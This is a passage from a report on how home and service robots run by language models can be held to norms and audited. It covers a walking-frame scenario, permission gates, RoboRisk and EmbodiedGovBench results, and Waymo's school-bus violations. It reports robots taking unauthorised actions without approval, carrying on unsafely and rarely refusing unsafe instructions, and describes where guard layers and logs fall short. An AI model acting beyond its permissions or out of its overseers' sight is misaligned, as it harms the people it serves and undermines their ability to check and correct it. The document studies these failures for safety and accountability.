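| Person or thing acted on | People, animals, and sharp, hot, fragile and electrical objects |
| Rights holder | None; the "trusted user" comes closest |
| Place and context | Occupied areas, children's spaces and recent events such as heating |
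| Manner | Routes, orientation and stable support, with no speeds, forces or distances |
| Ground of permission | The user's instruction, which can't override a "hard safety constraint" |
| What follows a breach | A new plan after a blocked action, but nothing about repairing harm |

The parts about injury are strong. The daughter, who instructs the robot, is presumably a trusted user, and none of the 13 rules mentions walking aids. The walking frame would therefore stay in the hallway only if the planner or a gate inferred that the resident might fall without it.

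Users can adapt the policy, so a designer could add a fourteenth rule that the robot may move a walking aid only if the person who uses it agrees. The action gate receives the policy, the current instruction and images, the robot's state, the last five actions and the proposed one. If the resident gave permission in an earlier conversation, the gate would have no record of it and might block a move the resident wanted. The designer would have to store each permission with the name of the person who gave it, and pass it to every gate.

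RoboRisk does not test whether a planner asks the right person for permission. Whenever a planner asked, the researchers told it that it could proceed. That kept the runs comparable, but a planner gained nothing by asking the right person. In the flat, a robot that phones the daughter about the frame will probably get the same answer, but the norm requires the resident's permission.

### What the wording leaves open

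The policy falls well short of a fully specified norm. It requires an "appropriate" orientation, a "suitable" support and a "feasible safer way". Vague words have an advantage over numbers because a model can apply them to objects that nobody listed, but two readers can reach different verdicts. When the researchers used a second decision model, OpenAI's Decisions API, as a task gate with the same policy, it blocked about 20% of the harmful goals in simulation, while Jev blocked about 52%.

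Some of this vagueness is easy to remove. For example, "within reach" could become "within a metre of the bed". A designer can keep the general rule for unforeseen objects and add exact rules for the few objects that would be most dangerous if misplaced.

Rules can also conflict. If the frame is across the front door when a fire breaks out, a rule to keep walking aids where their users left them counts against moving it, while a rule to keep exits clear requires moving it. Asimov's laws are ranked, so a robot's duty not to injure overrides its duty to obey. The LEASH policy puts hard safety constraints above the user's approval but doesn't identify which of its rules are hard or rank them against one another. Ranking would help with the fire, but it is too crude for some cases. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a nurse robot that ignores one patient's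 request for water because another is showing signs of cardiac arrest. The request for water should take priority if the other patient only wants a pillow.

A constitution can conflict with the model's training too. In one group of RoboRisk tasks, the user asks the robot to put a single sleeping pill, or some other medicine, in a relative's drink and states a limit of one. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol declined to give the first dose, which was within the limit, in all 15 runs, with or without the policy, while Gemini 4 Argon went ahead. The company that trained the model has therefore already given it some rules besides those the designer writes.

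It is also unclear whose norms a constitution should express. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* also describes an assistant robot that refuses to bring a homeowner a beer because the homeowner is an alcoholic. A worried relative might want that rule, but the homeowner might find it insulting. In the flat, the daughter set up the robot, so she might also edit its policy. If she can delete the rule about walking aids, it protects the resident only as long as the daughter agrees with it. A safer arrangement would let her add household preferences but require the resident's agreement to change any rule about the resident's body or belongings.

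### Harm labels and harmless wrongs

A benchmark's harm label determines what developers try to prevent. RoboRisk's label would probably cover the walking frame in the cupboard, because it includes situations likely to cause damage unless someone intervenes. But the person reviewing the video would still have to realise that the resident can't walk without the frame. A reviewer who sees only an ordinary tidy-up could mark the run as a safe success.

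The neighbour's ladder is different, since borrowing it endangers nobody. None of RoboRisk's tasks depends on who owns an object. The "permissible objects" category in ASIMOV-2.0 concerns properties such as fragility and whether something is liquid, not ownership. Jindal and colleagues took their injury scenarios from the records of about 100 American hospitals, so those scenarios leave out cases like this one, where nobody is hurt.

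Some benchmarks count wrongs that injure nobody. Sun and Zhang include offensive drawings on a whiteboard and tampering with the robot's settings. Their categories cover unauthorised changes to the computer, but not unauthorised use of a neighbour's ladder or a resident's bedside drawer. Zhao and colleagues' NormAct, a set of simulated errands, comes closer to covering such cases, with norms about private rooms and other people's belongings.

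Other recent work on robots points to the same gap. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that safety constraints on a robot's actions do not by themselves establish authorisation or privacy. *ARC* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A robot could cause no harm in any of these safety tests and still take a neighbour's ladder without permission whenever it needs to change a light bulb.

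A benchmark for such wrongs could reuse the matched pairs that separate action norms from informational ones. The robot would receive the same instruction twice, once with the resident's ladder in view and once with the neighbour's. It would pass only if it used the resident's ladder and asked about the neighbour's. These labels would be harder to produce than labels for injury, because whether the robot may borrow a ladder depends on the building, whereas reviewers in different countries would probably agree that a knife above a hand is dangerous.

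## Checking what a robot did against the norms

A benchmark result describes how a robot behaved in a test. Once the robot works in the flat, someone must also be able to find out whether it took the neighbour's ladder or moved the walking frame, and whether it had permission.

### What an auditor needs

To audit a physical act, an auditor needs a stated norm, a record of the act and its effect, and the facts that made the act permitted or forbidden. The auditor must also be independent of the robot, its maker and the family. The norm for the walking frame is written down, and an inspector from the local health service could be the auditor. The record and the facts about permission are harder to get.

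Suppose the robot has carried the frame to the cupboard. A good log entry might look like this invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:12 to 14:07:05 |
| Instruction | "Clear the hallway", by phone at 14:03:50 from the daughter's account |
| Object | Walking frame (97% confidence) |
| Likely owner | Resident (80% confidence) |
| Start | Hallway, against the wall beside the bedroom door |
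| End | Storage cupboard, 9.2 m from the start |
| Manner | Top speed 0.45 m/s, peak grip force 35 N |
| People in view | None; the resident entered the bedroom at 13:31 |
| Permission | None stored since the resident put the frame down at 13:30 |
| Software | Planner version 4.1, household policy version 12 |
| Images | One from before the grip, one from after the release |

The auditor can see from the log what moved, when, how far and how fast. The robot kept below the norm's limit of half a metre per second. It put the frame down far more than a metre from the frame's original position, which the norm permits only if the resident asked for that spot. To answer other questions, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

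| Question | What the entry contains | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the resident agree? | No stored permission | The resident's own account, since a nod or a remark may have gone unrecorded |
| Whose frame was it? | The robot's estimate | A receipt, a loan record or the resident's word |
| Who gave the instruction? | The account that placed the call | Confirmation that the daughter was using it |
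| Could the resident manage without the frame? | Nothing | An occupational therapist's assessment |

A designer can settle the first question in advance by adding to the norm that a move without a stored permission counts as a breach. The auditor could then always reach a verdict, though it would sometimes be unfair to a robot that had correctly understood a nod as permission. That trade-off seems acceptable for moving a walking frame, but requiring a stored permission to move a coffee cup would be silly.

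Another weakness is that the same software chose the act and wrote the log entry. If the planner had mistaken the walking frame for clutter, the log would list it as clutter, and an auditor searching for walking aids would find nothing. The two images help because the auditor can look at them without relying on the planner's labels.

### Recorders and transparency standards

Accident investigators already rely on recorders in aircraft and cars. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots called an ethical black box. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that an investigator could work out what the robot did and why. Many car recorders save data only when something like a crash triggers them. Continuous recording matters in the hallway because a robot putting a frame in a cupboard wouldn't trigger that kind of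 recorder.

The IEEE 7001 standard sets transparency requirements for autonomous systems and distinguishes several groups with different needs, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. The resident needs a plain explanation of why the frame is gone, while an investigator needs the data behind that explanation. Jenkins and colleagues add that logs and explanations must accurately reflect what the system did, and that they are of little use unless someone has the duty and power to act on them. They also warn that the necessary logs may belong to another company. In the case of the flat, the care agency might have to ask the robot's maker for them.

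Researchers already keep detailed records of robots in laboratories. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software for testing robots controlled by language models. For each trial, the software stores the set-up, everything the model observed, every batch of actions it produced and the reason the trial ended. Before each action, a series of guards can change it, or reject it and end the trial. One common guard reduces any command that exceeds the hardware's limits, and another restricts how far the robot can move in one action.

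The team used the software to give six models four unsafe instructions on a physical two-armed robot, and ran each combination 20 times. The models almost never refused, except when told to stab a baby doll. People then assessed the recordings through a web page.

An auditor could use records like these but would want a sealed copy of each original, because the software lets some tools edit a record, for example to add a verdict on safety. The auditor would also need to know what the guards had changed, because when a guard reduces a command, the robot carries out the reduced version.

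### Tests of whether a robot can be held to account

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring robots on seven properties besides task success, including whether the robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use, how quickly it responds when a person intervenes, and how complete its audit trail is. A complete trail records who requested an action, who carried it out, which policy check applied and whether anyone overrode it.

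In one worked example, a robot has to fetch a mug that it can't see, and it needs a supervisor's approval to open a certain cabinet. One system opens the cabinet without asking, while another asks first and gets approval after 1.2 seconds. Both deliver the mug, so they would score equally on a test of task success. The first system's audit trail scores only 0.6 out of 1, because it has no record of whether opening the cabinet was permissible.

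The team compared four planners in 125 simulated scenarios. In the 25 that involved restricted abilities, the three planners without a governance layer scored zero for audit completeness. Only about 5% of the abilities that one of them used were unauthorised, but it kept no record that anyone could have used to confirm this. The fourth planner, which had a permission checker and a logger, scored 1. It completed 69.6% of tasks across all the scenarios, compared with 88% to 89.6% for the others.

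These results are weak evidence of how robots in use would score. Two of the planners were simplified imitations of published systems, and the researchers wrote both the rules and the checker that enforced them. The better logs are also unsurprising, because the planner that kept them had a logger.

The same group's *Harnessing Embodied Agents* moves permission checks out of the planner and into a separate layer, so an auditor can inspect or change the rules without touching the model. In simulation, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the robot unsafely carried on in 22.2% of cases with the layer, down from 100% without it. Qin and colleagues draw on a distinction from research on software agents between blocking a forbidden action and penalising it afterwards. Both are necessary in a home, because the layer still missed about one unauthorised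 action in 26, and an auditor would have to find those afterwards.

Under *ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, each robot needs a separate permit for each class of task at each site. A robot with a permit to deliver meals in a care home would need another to deliver them in a resident's flat, and its record in the care home would not count towards it. Permits start as provisional. In the proposal's example, a robot that works around people in an institution earns full status after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved serious incident. A minor injury or a near miss automatically suspends the permit. Tasks that involve physically helping someone, such as getting out of bed, always require live supervision.

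Under these rules, someone would have to decide whether the frame in the cupboard was a near miss or a procedural deviation, which the scheme merely logs and counts against the robot. The resident was asleep and unhurt, but could have fallen on waking. The proposal's categories don't settle which it was, so the independent judge is still needed.

| Tool | Where people have tried it | Main result |
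|---|---|---|
| Inspect Robots | Physical robot arms in a laboratory | Full records of trials with six models and four unsafe instructions |
| EmbodiedGovBench | Simulation, 125 scenarios | Three planners with similar task success had overall governance scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.72 out of 1 |
| Separate layer for permission checks | Simulation, 1,000 trials | The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions |
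| ARC | Nowhere yet | None; its authors describe the thresholds as proposals without empirical validation |

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The best example so far of an outside check on machines in daily use comes from the road. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. This is close to a fully specified action norm. It applies to anyone operating a vehicle, and it forbids passing the bus while its lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. A breach can lead to a fine. Passengers can't give the car permission to pass, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether anyone consented.

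School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras photograph vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, so each picture shows both the pass and the extended stop arm that made it illegal. Waymo, which runs the robotaxis, has no control over the cameras.

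Even so, the district didn't notice the robotaxis at first, and none of its bus drivers had reported one. District police found the violations when they went back through the footage after a similar incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

By November 2025 the district had documented 19 violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka of the US road safety regulator NHTSA cited that number and asked whether the company had stopped driving at school times, as the district wanted. The count reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports six violations in Atlanta.

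Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. A fair comparison with robotaxis would need the number of times each group met a stopped bus, so this total doesn't show that robotaxis are safer.

Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the rule against obstructing the bus overrode the rule about waiting for it, and the car drove on.

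Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The district counted five more violations after Waymo announced the update on 5 November, although some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. In early December, the district and Waymo spent four hours testing two Waymo cars with seven school buses. The district's head of transportation said another two or three violations followed.

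A violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

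This incident shows why an outside record matters. If Waymo's log contains the assistant's answer, an auditor who had only that log could conclude that the car had a good reason to drive on. Footage from the bus's cameras showed that the answer was wrong. A home-care robot might log "the resident agreed" because the daughter said so. That entry could mislead an auditor in the same way, and there would be no outside footage to check it against.

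Both federal investigations are still open. The NTSB began its investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026), and has since added a violation from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It has not yet announced a probable cause.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that NHTSA opened its first evaluation in October 2025 in response to media reports. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced that evaluation with a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That is a bad sign for the fix, but opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

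Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The article also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### How many clean runs are enough

Four hours of testing in a parking lot could not have established that Waymo's fix worked, because a rare failure can easily stay hidden in a short test. Suppose a robot fails in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

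(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing n runs without a failure. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The tests of LEASH, the guardrail with three gates, included some clean records, but they are much shorter.

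| Runs without harm | Number | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with LEASH on a physical robot | 13 | 21% |
| All four models that caused no harm with LEASH on a physical robot | 52 | 5.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with LEASH in simulation | 276 | 1.1% |
| Clean runs needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 13 physical runs are therefore compatible with a robot that causes harm in one risky situation out of five. They are also weak evidence that LEASH helped Astra on the physical robot. Astra caused harm in two of 13 runs without LEASH and in none of 13 with it. If LEASH had made no difference, there would still be a 24% chance that both harmful runs were among those without it. The simulated results are much better evidence that LEASH helps.

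The bounds in the table are too optimistic if the runs are not independent. The 52 physical runs repeat the same 13 tasks with different models, and the 276 simulated runs are variations on 19 situations. But every task was designed to be hazardous, so an ordinary hour of tidying should produce less harm than these figures suggest.

Running 30,000 trials on a physical robot is possible but slow. Leet and colleagues took three to eight hours to run a model through 80 trials. At that pace, one robot would need 47 to 125 days of nonstop work, provided nothing broke. Even then, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. At that failure rate, it would make about one mistake every day.

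ARC's threshold has a similar problem. If a robot needs no interventions in 400 hours, the 95% upper bound on its intervention rate is 3/400 per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. A robot that needs one intervention in 400 hours also meets the threshold, and its upper bound is about 1.2 per 100 hours. To show with the same confidence that its rate is at most 0.25 per 100 hours, a robot would need to run for 1,200 hours without an intervention.

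Software updates add to the problem, because clean runs with one version are only indirect evidence about the next. Waymo's cars had the rule against obstructing priority vehicles before August 2025, but it caused this fault only after the new release changed something else. A home-robot maker that updates its planner every month would never finish 30,000 runs on one version with a single test robot. It would need many robots, or records from the homes where its robots already work.

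### The audit's own privacy problem

Records of what a robot did in a home also contain information about the people there. To check one move of the walking frame, an auditor may need pictures of the hallway, the time the resident went to bed and a recording of what the resident said when the robot asked for permission. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the logging that makes an agent accountable can become surveillance. Their example is a medical agent whose audit trail holds intimate details about patients. They also ask what happens when someone else with access to the data uses it for another purpose. In the flat, the daughter could use a log meant for checking the robot to see how often the resident gets up at night.

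The audit therefore needs its own informational norms. In the case of the frame, the subject is the resident, the sender is the robot's recorder and the recipient is the health service's inspector. The information types are the log entry, the images and any conversation about the frame from that afternoon. A suitable transmission principle is that the inspector may see these records only after a complaint or a fall, with the resident's consent, and may use them only to judge what the robot did.

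Jenkins and colleagues list several technical remedies as directions for research on AI agents in general. One is a layered audit trail, in which different people can open different parts. Another is retention rules that separate routine data from evidence that someone may need later. The two could work together in the flat as follows, with retention periods given only as illustrations.

| Layer | Contents | Who may see it | Kept for |
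|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | What moved, when, where to, and the result of the permission check | The resident, and anyone the resident chooses | One year |
| Evidence | Images and speech from around each move of a protected object, such as the frame | The inspector, after a complaint or a fall | 60 days, or until the case ends |
| Raw recording | Everything else the cameras and microphones picked up | Nobody, unless there is an injury | One day |

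The resident might not notice a problem within a day, so the short limit on raw recordings will sometimes destroy useful evidence. A longer limit would better protect the resident from the robot, but it would also give anyone who wants the recordings more time to obtain them. The short limit seems better because the evidence layer already covers the objects that matter most.

Selective disclosure means revealing only the part of a record that answers a legitimate question. The maker needs to know that planner version 4.1 moved a walking aid without permission, but not who lives in the flat or when they sleep. The daughter could learn that the robot followed the norm all week without seeing any pictures. Jenkins and colleagues suggest testing such systems by whether developers, users, regulators and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal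 information.

They also mention cryptographic integrity checks. The recorder could compute a short code from each entry and store it with the health service, which would learn nothing about the resident from the code. If anyone later altered the entry, it would no longer match the code. ARC proposes something similar for its assessment records, but notes that a matching code proves only that nobody has changed a record since its creation, not that the record was accurate.

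A designer can also reduce what the robot captures. For meal deliveries in a care home, ARC uses thermal and depth sensors, and allows ordinary video only for brief, authorised fault-finding. It cites research in which residents found ordinary cameras more intrusive than thermal ones. A depth sensor could probably recognise a walking frame by its shape and measure how far it moved, but it could not read the name on a label. If two people in a home used the same model of frame, the auditor might not be able to tell whose frame the robot had taken.

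An inspector can estimate how often rare failures happen without watching everything. If the inspector opens the records of 300 randomly chosen moves from many homes and finds no breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, and the other records can stay sealed. Residents would need to agree to random checks in advance, since nobody in those homes has complained. Those who refuse might have different experiences from those who agree.

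The resident's consent doesn't cover visitors who appear in the recordings, such as the nurse who comes twice a week or a neighbour who might stop by to ask about a ladder. The robot could blur visitors' faces and leave out their speech unless it touches them or their belongings, and it should tell them at the door that it records.
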